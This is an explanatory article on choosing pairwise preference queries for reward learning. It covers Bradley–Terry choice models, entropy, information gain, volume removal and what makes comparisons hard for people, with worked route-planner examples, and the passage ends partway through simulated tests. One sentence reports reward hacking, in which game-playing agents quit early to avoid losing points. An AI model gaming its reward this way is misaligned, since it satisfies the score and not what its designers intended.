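# Choosing Preference Questions That Are Informative and Easy to Answer

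## How a machine learns preferences by asking for comparisons

Preference-based learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from their choices. A program, called the learner, shows the person two options, such as two driving routes, two robot arm movements or two chatbot answers, and asks which is better. Each question is called a query. The learner uses the answers to a series of queries to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores every possible option. A planner or a robot can then look for the option with the highest score.

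People have limited time and patience, so much of the research is about which pairs to show them. Each answer should be informative for the learner and easy for the person to give, but these two aims sometimes conflict.

### Trajectories, features and reward weights

Much of the vocabulary comes from robotics. A trajectory is the series of situations a system passes through in one complete course of behaviour, together with the action it takes in each. A robot arm carrying a cup to a table follows a trajectory, and so does a car driving between towns. A segment is a short excerpt from a trajectory.

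A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024), which presents a system for learning preferences with the help of a language model, gives the example of a route planner whose features include speed, safety, smoothness and scenic view. Every route gets a number for each feature.

The usual assumption is that a person's reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features:

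R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The reward weights w₁, w₂ and so on measure how much each feature counts for this person, and the learner has to estimate them. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not change how any pair is ranked, so Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) restrict them to a fixed range in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

The weighted sum is convenient but can be wrong. Engineers typically choose the features by hand, and Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) warn in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that a poor set gives an inaccurate model of the person. If a driver hates left turns and the planner has no feature for them, queries about speed and scenery will never reveal it. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn extra features from the comparisons. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian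 Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) argues more broadly that linear rewards are not expressive enough, but acknowledges that neural networks and similar models have many more parameters, which makes it much harder to choose queries well.

### Why ask for comparisons

When an engineer writes the reward function by hand, a common problem is reward hacking, where the system finds behaviour that scores well but isn't what the engineer intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points.

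A machine could also ask people to score each trajectory, but it is hard to know what number a given swing of a robot arm deserves, and Biyik and colleagues argue that people cannot assign such numbers reliably. A score has no fixed reference point, so one person's 7 may be another's 5, or the same person's 5 an hour later. In a comparison, each option is the reference point for the other.

People could also demonstrate what they want, but steering a robot arm with many joints is hard even for experts, and people do not always demonstrate the behaviour they would like to get. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites driving research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. To answer a comparison, a person only has to recognise the better behaviour, not produce it.

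The drawback is that each comparison conveys little information. A demonstration shows an entire trajectory, whereas the answer to "A or B?" has only two possible values. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this can lead a learner to attribute a person's choices to the wrong cause. This is why researchers are interested in picking the pairs carefully.

### What one answer tells the learner

People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a model of how choices depend on rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

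P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Only the difference in reward matters. If A and B are equally good, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, and if A leads by 3 it is 95%. Near ties therefore produce answers close to coin tosses, and lopsided pairs produce predictable ones. Many versions multiply the difference by a coefficient β, which stands for the person's consistency: at β = 0 the answers are random, and at a large β the person almost always picks the option with the higher reward. (The model is an idealisation. Fatigue, the order of the questions and the way a choice is described can all influence real answers, and the formula leaves them out.)

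The learner holds a probability for each possible set of weights. Before any answers these probabilities form the prior; after some answers they form the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) × P(weights)

The machine multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the probability that a person with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

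For example, a route planner might score routes on two features, speed and scenery, and have only two hypotheses about its user. The user either values speed more (weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for scenery) or values scenery more (0.2 and 0.8). Nothing favours either hypothesis at first, so each starts at 50%. The planner offers a choice between a motorway, with 3 points for speed and 1 for scenery, and a coast road, with 1 point for speed and 2 for scenery.

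| Hypothesis | Reward of motorway | Reward of coast road | Chance of choosing motorway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User values speed | 2.6 | 1.2 | 80% |
| User values scenery | 1.4 | 1.8 | 40% |

The user picks the motorway. For the first hypothesis the product is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, and for the second it is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives new probabilities of 67% that the user values speed and 33% that the user values scenery.

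The planner has learned only a little from this answer, because a scenery lover would still take the motorway four times in ten under this model. Picking the coast road would have been more informative, since the same calculation would have put the probability of "values scenery" at 75%.

In practice, weights are continuous and there are usually more than two features, so a learner cannot list every hypothesis. Biyik and colleagues instead draw a large random sample of weight sets in proportion to their current probability, and use it to approximate the whole distribution.

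### Entropy

To say how much an answer has taught, researchers need a measure of uncertainty. The usual choice is entropy. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit before the toss. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" will usually be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

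The route planner starts with even odds that its user values speed, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose the next two queries offer the same trade-off between speed and scenery on other journeys, and the user chooses the faster road each time. Each answer doubles the odds that the user values speed.

| Answers so far | Probability that the user values speed | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
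| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.50 |

(Multiplying the effects of successive answers in this way assumes that each answer depends only on the current pair and the person's weights, and not on what the person said before. Bıyık and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2020 work.)

Entropy can also go up. If the user chose the coast road on the fourth query, the probability of "values speed" would drop from 89% to about 73%, and entropy would rise back to 0.85 bits. The learner has to choose a query before it gets the answer, so it judges each query by the average fall in entropy over the possible answers, called the information gain. A single comparison cannot yield more than 1 bit on average because it has only two possible answers, and the motorway query yields much less.

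### The active learning loop

In passive collection, somebody picks the pairs beforehand, often at random. In active learning, the learner uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start with a prior over the reward weights. The hypotheses may all be equally likely, but the learner can also begin with a hint. Bıyık and colleagues start from a few demonstrations, and Mahmud and colleagues have a language model turn the user's written instructions into a first guess at the weights.
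2. Score the candidate queries with an acquisition function, which is a formula for how worthwhile each one looks, and pick the best.
3. Show the pair to the person and record the answer.
4. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule and go back to step 2, until the estimate is good enough or another question would cost more than it is worth.

Most learners look only one question ahead. Planning the best sequence of questions, where each depends on earlier answers, is computationally intractable in general.

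In the work that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, active selection with acquisition functions that target uncertainty often does better than random selection, but random selection has done about as well in some experiments. They consider it an open question which function suits which task.

The candidates in step 2 can come from a fixed pool of trajectories that the designers collect beforehand. The learner searches among pairs of them, as the route planner of Mahmud and colleagues does. Even a pool of 100 trajectories contains 4,950 pairs. Searching the pool is fairly quick, but the learner can only ask about behaviour that is in it.

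Alternatively, the learner can generate a query from scratch by searching over starting situations and pairs of action sequences for the combination with the highest score. Biyik and colleagues make both trajectories start from the same situation so that the person can compare them. This approach gives the learner far more freedom, but it has to solve a hard optimisation problem before every question while the person waits. Biyik and colleagues report that participants in one earlier study complained about the speed. Their remedy is to prepare a batch of queries at once, which shortens the wait, but the later questions in a batch cannot take account of the answers to the earlier ones.

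Systems that learn by trial and error often fall somewhere in between, because their pool consists of their own recent behaviour and changes as they improve. Early in training that behaviour can be very bad, so people may have to compare a poor trajectory with an irrelevant one.

### Uses, and the cost of an answer

Researchers have applied preference-based learning to robot arms, simulated cars and the gait of exoskeletons (powered frames that help people walk). Mahmud and colleagues tested their route planner on street data from American cities. The best-known use is in language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, where the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, a neural network learns a reward function from their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

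Papers in the field commonly report how many queries a method needed. This is easy to count, but the burden on annotators also depends on the time and mental effort each answer takes. The time alone varies widely. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to collect preference data for language models, annotators spent from 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to read a deliberately challenging request and two long answers and choose between them. Marking the good and bad passages as well brought the total to 455 seconds, only 9% more, probably because reading and weighing the answers carefully was already most of the work.

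Ranking methods by how many queries they need can put them in the wrong order. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones. They measured how long people took to answer different kinds of question, and used simulated annotators to count how many questions the program needed to reach 75% accuracy.

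| Kind of question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1,310 | about 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words, and label it | 6.5 | 468 | about 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | about 55 minutes |

The totals are rough because they come from multiplying the two middle columns. Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but picking one word from four takes slightly less time in total.

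## What makes a comparison hard, and how effort is measured

People can find a comparison hard for at least five reasons, and several of them can apply to the same pair. These reasons call for different remedies. A clearer video helps someone who cannot see the difference between two robot movements, but not someone who likes both equally. Contu, in a doctoral thesis on surveys that ask people to choose between options, notes that the field has no common definition of task complexity.

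### Five sources of difficulty

The most familiar source of difficulty is a near tie, where both options are about equally good for the person. Someone who values a sea view as much as saving ten minutes will hesitate between a coast road and a motorway that is ten minutes faster, even though the two roads are very different.

Two options are hard to compare when each has large advantages over the other, even if one is clearly better for the person. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) illustrates this with three mobile phone plans. The last column shows the monthly bill for a customer who uses 11 GB of data.

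| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB | Bill at 11 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $11.00 | $3.45 | $48.95 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 | $49.60 |
| C | $10.95 | $4.45 | $59.90 |

Plans A and B each save this customer between $10 and $11 compared with plan C. The customer can easily see that A beats C, because A costs five cents more in fees but a dollar less per gigabyte. Seeing that B beats C takes arithmetic, because B costs $21.05 more in fees but $31.35 less in data.

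Shubatt and Yang capture the contrast with a ratio:

ratio = total difference in value / sum of the differences on each feature, all counted as positive

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, and 0 when the two are exactly tied. For A against C it is 0.99. For B against C it is 10.30 / (21.05 + 31.35), or about 0.20.

They tested the ratio on 662 pairs of phone plans with two to four kinds of charge. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so every question had a correct answer, and choosing the cheaper plan could earn them more. The error rate was around 5% when one plan was better or nearly better on every charge, and about five times as high for the pairs with the lowest ratios. The pattern held after controlling for the amount of money at stake, so near ties alone cannot explain it.

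Sometimes a comparison is hard because the person cannot perceive the difference between the options. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that must learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be the favourite. If the robot chooses questions only to halve the possibilities, it will ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A correct answer would rule out half the speeds, but the owner cannot tell the two movements apart.

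A difference that people can't see can still matter a great deal to them. On a small screen, a robot arm that clears a wine glass by two millimetres may look identical to one that chips it, but the owner of the glass would strongly prefer the first.

A comparison can also contain too much to watch or hold in mind. If two one-minute videos play one after the other, the person has to remember the first while watching the second. Surveys have a similar problem. Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek, in *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*, point out that two options with few attributes are easier to compare than five options with many. They report that DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, measured complexity in five ways:

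- the number of options
- the number of attributes
- how much the attribute levels vary across the options
- how much the levels vary within an option, on average
- how much the options differ in that internal variation.

Cutting material reduces the effort needed to answer a question, but *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) mentions the concern that a survey that is too simple may omit something that matters to the decision. For example, a robot video that ends before the cup reaches the table is quicker to watch but leaves out the spill that follows.

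A comparison can also be hard when the person lacks the knowledge to judge or doesn't know what the options are for. Most patients cannot say which of two explanations of a drug interaction is more accurate. A viewer who sees a slow arm movement and a fast one cannot say which is better without knowing whether the arm is holding a full cup. Bıyık and colleagues began their user study by describing the features in plain language and asking participants to rank them, to encourage consistent preferences.

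### Which of these the Bradley–Terry model can represent

The Bradley–Terry model already covers near ties, where it predicts that the person chooses almost at random. It cannot represent opposing differences, because it depends only on total reward. With a single value of β, the person's consistency, it predicts almost the same error rate for A against C as for B against C.

One way to repair this is to let β vary from query to query:

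P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(C)(R(A) − R(B)))

Here C measures the query's complexity. Danthurebandara and colleagues use a model of this kind, following DeShazo and Fermo and the economists Joffre Swait and Wiktor Adamowicz. If β falls when videos are long or trade-offs are steep, the formula can account for both overload and opposing differences.

The designer still has to pick a good measure of complexity. Swait and Adamowicz used entropy. They calculated the chance of each answer from the rewards and treated a query as more complex the closer those chances were to equal. They intended entropy to summarize many kinds of complexity. With two options, however, it depends only on the difference in reward, so it would again rate the two phone-plan comparisons as equally complex, while Shubatt and Yang's ratio distinguishes them.

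Swait and Adamowicz also proposed that as complexity rises, people put in more effort up to a point and then switch to shortcuts, and that answers are least consistent at middling complexity because different people use different shortcuts. With one set of values that Danthurebandara and colleagues took from their empirical work, β is lowest for pairs that people would split about 90 to 10, where it is roughly 72% of its value for a completely one-sided pair. It rises again for near ties, but this has little effect on choices because β multiplies the difference in reward, which is close to zero for those pairs.

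For differences that are too small to notice, Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "About Equal", and a threshold δ that the difference in reward has to overcome:

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and "About Equal" takes the remaining probability. When δ = 0, that remainder is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary one. When δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, a person facing an exact tie says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If A leads by 3, the person picks A 88% of the time, says "About Equal" 10% of the time and picks B 2% of the time.

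However, the threshold applies to differences in reward, not to visible ones. The chipped wine glass makes a large difference in reward, so the model predicts a confident choice, when in fact the person can't see the difference and is guessing.

Neither extension accounts for missing knowledge. The formula assumes that the person has stable weights and knows each option's features. A low β can model random guessing, but people who misunderstand a question often misunderstand it in the same way. Their answers then agree, and the learner treats them as strong evidence for the wrong weights.

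### Easy, quick and uninformative are different things

A query is easy if the person can answer it confidently and correctly, even if answering takes a while. Suppose two one-minute videos show a robot carrying a cup, and in one of them the robot drops it in the last second. The choice is obvious, but only after two minutes of viewing. People can also answer a hard query quickly. Someone who sees at once that 4.9 and 5.1 m/s look the same may pick one at random within seconds.

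An easy question can still be informative, because an answer that is obvious to the person may not be obvious to the learner. For example, a vegetarian can choose immediately between a steakhouse and a vegetarian restaurant, and the answer is very informative for a restaurant guide that has no data about that user. Choosing between a fresh meal and a spoiled one is just as easy but uninformative, since everyone gives the same answer. A choice between two identical videos is uninformative and also impossible to answer properly.

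### How researchers measure difficulty and effort

Errors are the most direct measure, but they require the researcher to know the right answer. Shubatt and Yang had people choose for somebody else, so that the right answer depended on calculation rather than taste. For choices between payments at different dates, they didn't know the participants' true preferences, so they estimated how much people discount the future from the choices themselves and counted departures from that estimate as errors. Such an "error" may be a mistake, or the person may simply be more patient than average.

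Simulated users avoid the problem because the researcher sets their reward weights. Bıyık and colleagues used them to count wrong answers. But a question is hard for a simulated user only if the choice formula makes it hard. If the formula makes only near ties hard, a low error rate cannot show that the questions would suit a person who has to watch the videos.

Researchers can also repeat a question and check whether the answer changes. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments with phone plans and dated payments, people answered 50 questions, and 10 of the problems came up again later. Repetition detects guessing even when no correct answer is known, but it misses misunderstandings that persist. People who remember their earlier answers will also look more consistent than they are.

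The share of people who skip a question or say they cannot tell is easy to collect, and it includes doubt that a forced choice would hide. However, it also depends on who is answering. Carvalho and Silverman (2019), in *Complexity and Sophistication*, randomly gave some participants harder investment problems and offered some of them a simple alternative. Less skilled participants often chose the alternative even when it was worse. Some people, on the other hand, would rather guess than admit they cannot tell. People may also skip because the options are tied, too long to read or about an unfamiliar subject, and a skip does not show which.

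Ease ratings come closer to the person's experience. After each query, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rate how easy the choice was on a 7-point scale, and separately asked whether they could tell the options apart. The second question lets them distinguish differences people couldn't perceive from decisions people found difficult. Shubatt and Yang asked people how certain they were that they had chosen well, and found more doubt where the ratio was low.

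Researchers can also use ratings to check the difficulty measures they compute from the options. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, an unfinished project based on a survey about health risks, respondents rated the difficulty of each choice they made. The usual complexity measures did not fully explain the ratings, which also depended on how close the options were in value and on limits to people's mental resources. A complexity formula therefore cannot entirely replace asking people. But asking takes time, different people use the same scale differently, and a person can feel sure of a wrong answer.

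Response time can be recorded without an extra question, but it includes reading and viewing as well as deciding. A long pause may mean careful thought or an interruption such as a phone call, and hasty guesses and obvious answers both produce short times. There is reason to expect near ties to be slow. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) cites a theory by Steven Shugan in which the effort of thinking is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in value, so halving the difference quadruples the effort. At an exact tie the effort would be infinite, so at some point people must give up and pick one.

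The NASA Task Load Index measures workload over a whole task. The person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, the person then compares these factors in 15 pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Because people usually fill it in after a session, the index can show that one way of choosing queries is more tiring than another, but not which queries made it so. A slow program can also raise the frustration score even when the questions are simple.

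In robotics, it makes sense to look at the whole session, because a question that is simple by itself may be tiring if it is unrelated to the one before. Bıyık and colleagues list *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki, 2019) among attempts to reduce the burden on people by asking more natural questions. The "teacher" in the title is the person who answers the robot's questions.

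### Near ties on purpose

Market researchers have long used near ties deliberately. In conjoint analysis, they show people descriptions of products and use the answers to estimate how much people value each feature. A pair of products has utility balance if the researcher currently estimates that the two are about equally attractive.

In *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (1996), Huber and Zwerina argued that such pairs save money. Researchers had traditionally designed surveys as if they knew nothing about what people valued. Huber and Zwerina started from reasonable guesses and rearranged the products to make the choices closer. Across five survey designs, this cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50%. The reduction was smaller but still substantial when the initial guesses were badly wrong. Hauser and Toubia report that in one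 of the designs, 11 of the 15 pairs were balanced, compared with none in the conventional version, and efficiency rose by 33%.

The mathematics of the Bradley–Terry model explains why. With β = 1, one answer adds the following amount of information about the weight of a feature:

p(1 − p) × (difference in that feature)²

where p is the chance of choosing A. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at an exact tie and less than 0.05 when p is 95%. So a close choice is worth about five times as much as a lopsided one, provided that the options differ equally in the feature. For 4.9 against 5.1 m/s the difference is only 0.2, and the result is 0.01 even at a tie. If the speeds differ by 4 m/s and something else makes up for it, the result is 4, or 400 times as much.

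The most valuable pairs by this formula are therefore close overall but far apart on individual features. In Shubatt and Yang's experiment, such pairs had the lowest ratios, and people made the most errors on them. The formula doesn't account for this higher error rate because it holds β constant.

Danthurebandara and colleagues designed surveys that allow for this effect by assuming that consistency varies with entropy. Each survey had 15 pairs, with four attributes per option. Across 88 sets of assumptions about people's preferences, these surveys matched or beat others that ignored complexity. They compared the surveys only within the model, so the gain depends on real people behaving as Swait and Adamowicz proposed.

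Hauser and Toubia found in data from real respondents that balanced questions can increase response error. They studied Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a popular commercial program that asks people how strongly they prefer one of two products to the other, and picks each pair to be as balanced as possible given the answers so far. In a survey about laptop bags, 80 people answered questions from the program and 88 answered a fixed set that did not aim for balance. The estimated response error was 16% larger for the program's questions, although some researchers had expected harder questions to make people concentrate and answer more accurately.

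In simulations, the program's questions were 26.5% less efficient than the fixed set. Unlike a simple choice, a rating of strength is informative even if one product is far ahead, because its information doesn't depend on a p(1 − p) factor, which is largest when the products are close. If every pair is an exact tie, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every answer at zero, so the answers cannot show how large the weights are.

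The program also overestimated the weights. Its predictions contain errors, and the pair that looks most balanced is often one whose predicted preference is too close to zero. The actual answer then tends to show a larger preference than predicted, which pushes the estimates up. In one simulation, a feature with a true weight of 10 was estimated at 11.8, and one with a true weight of 100 at 111.6.

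Such distortions can affect business decisions. In the laptop survey, people seemed willing to pay about $28 for a handle according to the program's questions, but less than $16 according to the fixed ones. (Different people answered the two versions, so chance differences between the groups may account for part of the gap.)

Hauser and Toubia object to balance in ratings. They accept that balance can help when people simply choose, and they prove that for choices between two options, the best questions get closer to a tie as people answer more accurately. For an inconsistent respondent, pairs that are further apart work better.

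## The learner's uncertainty and the human's uncertainty

A learner can assign a 50% probability to each answer for two different reasons. The restaurant guide with no data about its user cannot predict the choice between a steakhouse and a vegetarian restaurant, although the user knows the answer at once. It also cannot predict the choice between two nearly identical steakhouses, but the user has trouble deciding between those.

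Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The learner's uncertainty is how poorly the learner can predict the person's answer. The human's uncertainty is how undecided the person would be, given their true reward weights. The true weights are unknown, so the learner averages the human's uncertainty over every set of weights that is still possible.

Four queries for the route planner show how the learner's uncertainty can differ from the human's. As before, the user either values speed more (weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for scenery) or values scenery more (0.2 and 0.8), and each hypothesis has a probability of 50%. The percentages for the queries follow from the Bradley–Terry model.

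| Query | Road 1 compared with road 2 | Chance of choosing road 1 if the user values speed | Chance of choosing road 1 if the user values scenery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The same on speed and scenery | 50% | 50% |
| B | 5 points better on speed, 5 points worse on scenery | 95% | 5% |
| C | 3 points better on both | 95% | 95% |
| D | 1.4 points better on speed, 1.4 points worse on scenery | 70% | 30% |

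Query A is a tie for everyone. In query B, each of the two types of user has a clear favourite, and their favourites differ. In query C, everyone prefers road 1. Query D offers the same trade-off as query B on a smaller scale.

### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose queries for a simulated self-driving car by volume removal, a rule that aims to eliminate as much of the space of possible reward weights as it can with each answer. If people never made mistakes, an answer would rule out all the weights inconsistent with it, and the ideal query would cut the remaining space in half. In the simulations, their learner found the right reward function faster than learners that did not choose queries actively or did not generate their own.

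Because people make mistakes, an answer usually makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. "Volume" then means the total probability of all the weights before the learner rescales it to 1, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) explain in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. If the user picks road 1 in query B, the planner multiplies 0.5 by 0.95 for the first hypothesis and 0.5 by 0.05 for the second. The results, 0.475 and 0.025, add up to 0.5. The total was 1 before the answer, so the answer removed half the volume.

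In general, an answer removes 1 minus the probability that the learner gave it beforehand. Bıyık and Sadigh look at whichever answer would remove less, and pick the query for which that amount is largest. This protects the learner against an unhelpful answer. Bıyık and colleagues use the average over the possible answers instead. If the learner expects road 1 with probability P₁ and road 2 with probability P₂, the average is:

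volume removal = P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂) = 1 − (P₁² + P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are averages over all the possible weights. With two options, the highest possible score is 0.5, which a query reaches when P₁ and P₂ are both 50%. Queries A, B and D score 0.5, and query C scores 0.095.

A learner can also rank queries by the entropy of the predicted answer, which is the learner's uncertainty in bits. Queries A, B and D have an entropy of 1 bit, and query C has 0.29 bits. With two options, this always gives the same ranking as volume removal, because both scores depend only on P₁, are highest at 50% and fall off equally on either side. With three or more possible answers, the rankings can differ. Neither score distinguishes query A from query B.

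### Deriving information gain

Information gain is the average fall in the entropy of the reward weights:

information gain = H(weights) − average of H(weights after the answer)

This formula mentions only the learner's knowledge of the weights, but it also accounts for how undecided the person is. To see why, start from Bayes' rule in this form:

P(weights | answer) / P(weights) = P(answer | weights) / P(answer)

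Take the logarithm of both sides, and average over every combination of weights and answer in proportion to its probability. The left side becomes the fall in the entropy of the weights. The right side becomes the entropy of the predicted answer, minus the average entropy of the answer for a person with known weights. Therefore:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

= learner's uncertainty − expected human's uncertainty

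Both formulas give the same result for Query B. Before the answer, the two hypotheses are equally likely, so the entropy of the weights is 1 bit. After either answer, one hypothesis has a probability of 95% and the other 5%, so the entropy falls by 0.71 bits to 0.29 bits. In the second formula, the learner's prediction of the answer is 50/50, so its entropy is 1 bit. A user with either set of weights picks their favourite with 95% probability, so the entropy of their answer is 0.29 bits. The difference is again 0.71 bits.

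| Query | Volume removal | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Human's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.095 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Queries A and C are equally useless, because the user can't decide in query A and the planner can already predict the user's answer in query C. The earlier choice between the motorway and the coast road resembles query D and has an information gain of about an eighth of a bit.

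Suppose the household robot is learning its owner's favourite speed, and the owner's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from that speed. Asking the owner to choose between 3 and 7 m/s splits the possible favourite speeds in half, and so does asking about 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, so both questions have a volume removal score of 0.5. But the information gain is about 0.7 bits for 3 and 7 m/s, and about 0.007 bits for 4.9 and 5.1 m/s.

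With continuous weights, the learner works from a random sample of possible weight sets. For each one, it calculates

P(answer | weights) × log₂ [P(answer | weights) / P(answer)]

for both answers and adds the two results. The average over the sample is the estimated information gain. Here P(answer) is the average chance of that answer across the sample. Bıyık and colleagues point out that this takes about as much computation as volume removal. Researchers in other branches of active learning already used information gain.

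Information gain gives every bit of information about the weights equal value, even if it makes no difference to what the machine should do. If the motorway is the best route under both remaining hypotheses, finding out which one is true won't change the planner's choice. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes that earlier work had shown that rules targeting uncertainty about the weights are suboptimal, and had proposed a rule based on regret, which is the reward a person loses when the machine acts on the wrong weights. According to *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for active preference-based learning, the regret approach suits cases where the goal is to find the best behaviour rather than the reward function itself.

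### Why two identical options maximise volume removal

Query A shows that a tie can score as well as the best possible question. Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 1) that a query whose options are all identical gets the highest possible volume removal score.

The version of the score that uses sampled weights shows why. Suppose the learner has a sample of 100 weight sets. For each of the two options, it calculates the chance of choosing that option under each weight set and adds up the 100 chances. It then squares the two sums, adds the squares and picks the query with the lowest total.

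For each weight set the two chances add up to 1, so the two sums always add up to 100. Because they have a fixed total, their squares add up to the least when both sums are 50. With identical options every chance is 50%, so both sums are 50 and the squares add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, the lowest possible total. Query B also reaches 5,000 if half the sample values speed and half values scenery. For query C the sums are 95 and 5, and the total is 9,050.

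(The proof as printed contains a slip. Its middle line squares each chance before averaging over the weights, whereas the score takes the average first. With the squares taken first, query A would score 0.5 and query B only 0.095, which contradicts the researchers' own statement that volume removal rates such queries equally. The theorem still holds, because identical options reach the maximum in both versions.)

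In the table, volume removal gives queries A and B the same score, but it favors ties when the hypotheses are not equally likely. Suppose the planner assigns a 60% probability to the hypothesis that the user values speed. The predicted probability that the user picks road 1 in query B is then 59%, so the query's volume removal score falls to 0.48. Query A still scores 0.5, because its two answers remain equally likely whatever probabilities the planner assigns to the hypotheses. The information gain of query B hardly changes, at 0.69 bits.

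This also helps explain why near-identical trajectories come up so often. They give a prediction close to 50% under every hypothesis, whereas a query like B gets close to 50% only if the probabilities of the hypotheses balance. *APReL* describes similar trajectories as a frequent result of volume removal, and as the reason other researchers developed a rule that selects for disagreement.

Identical options get the top score under volume removal, but the method has still worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect search. A learner that generates trajectories from scratch adjusts them step by step and can stop at a query that scores higher than similar queries but not the highest overall. Such a query may be quite informative. A better search would make the learner worse because it would find the identical options. Adding "About Equal" as a third answer also prevents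 identical options from getting the top score.

The failure depends on the choice formula as well. To draw random weights more quickly, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley–Terry probability with a simpler expression:

min(1, e^(lead of the chosen option in reward))

This equals 1 if the person picks the option with the higher reward, and less than 1 otherwise. If a learner also used it to score queries, a query with identical options would remove no volume, because both answers would have a value of 1. If each query's score were the smaller of its two possible removals, query B would score nearly half, query D a little over a quarter, and queries A and C zero. Information gain ranks them in the same order. Theorem 1 therefore applies to volume removal with Bradley–Terry probabilities, not to every rule called volume removal.

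### What the theoretical guarantees are worth

Volume removal had one apparent advantage, a mathematical guarantee for learners that look only one question ahead. Bıyık and Sadigh report that such a learner can remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, using at most ln(1/ε) times as many queries. For example, with three times as many queries, it removes at least 95% as much.

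But a question can remove volume without teaching the learner anything. Asking someone to choose between two identical options halves the volume every time, whatever the person answers. Ten such questions remove 99.9% of the original volume, but once the learner rescales the probabilities, they are the same as at the start. In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that we can infer little from the guarantee about how well the learner learns.

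They claimed a similar guarantee for information gain in 2019 and withdrew it in 2020. The guarantee requires that the expected benefit of a query never grows as more answers come in. Information gain does not meet this condition, because an unexpected answer can make the learner less sure of the weights, and the same query can then be more informative than it was before. The case for information gain therefore rests on what it measures and how well it performs in experiments.

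### Tests with simulated users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated domains. One was an abstract linear system with six features. In the other three, the features described how a car drove, how a robot threw an object at baskets, and how a Fetch robot (a mobile robot with an arm) reached for a target among obstacles. The throwing features, for example, were the object's greatest distance and height, the number of flips, and how close it landed to a basket.

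The researchers drew 100 sets of true weights at random, one for each simulated user. They generated 500,000 candidate queries from random actions, and the learner searched this pool for the best query each time. The simulated users answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they sometimes chose the option with the lower reward.

The researchers measured progress by comparing the direction of the estimated weights with the direction of the true weights. This measure, which they call alignment, is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

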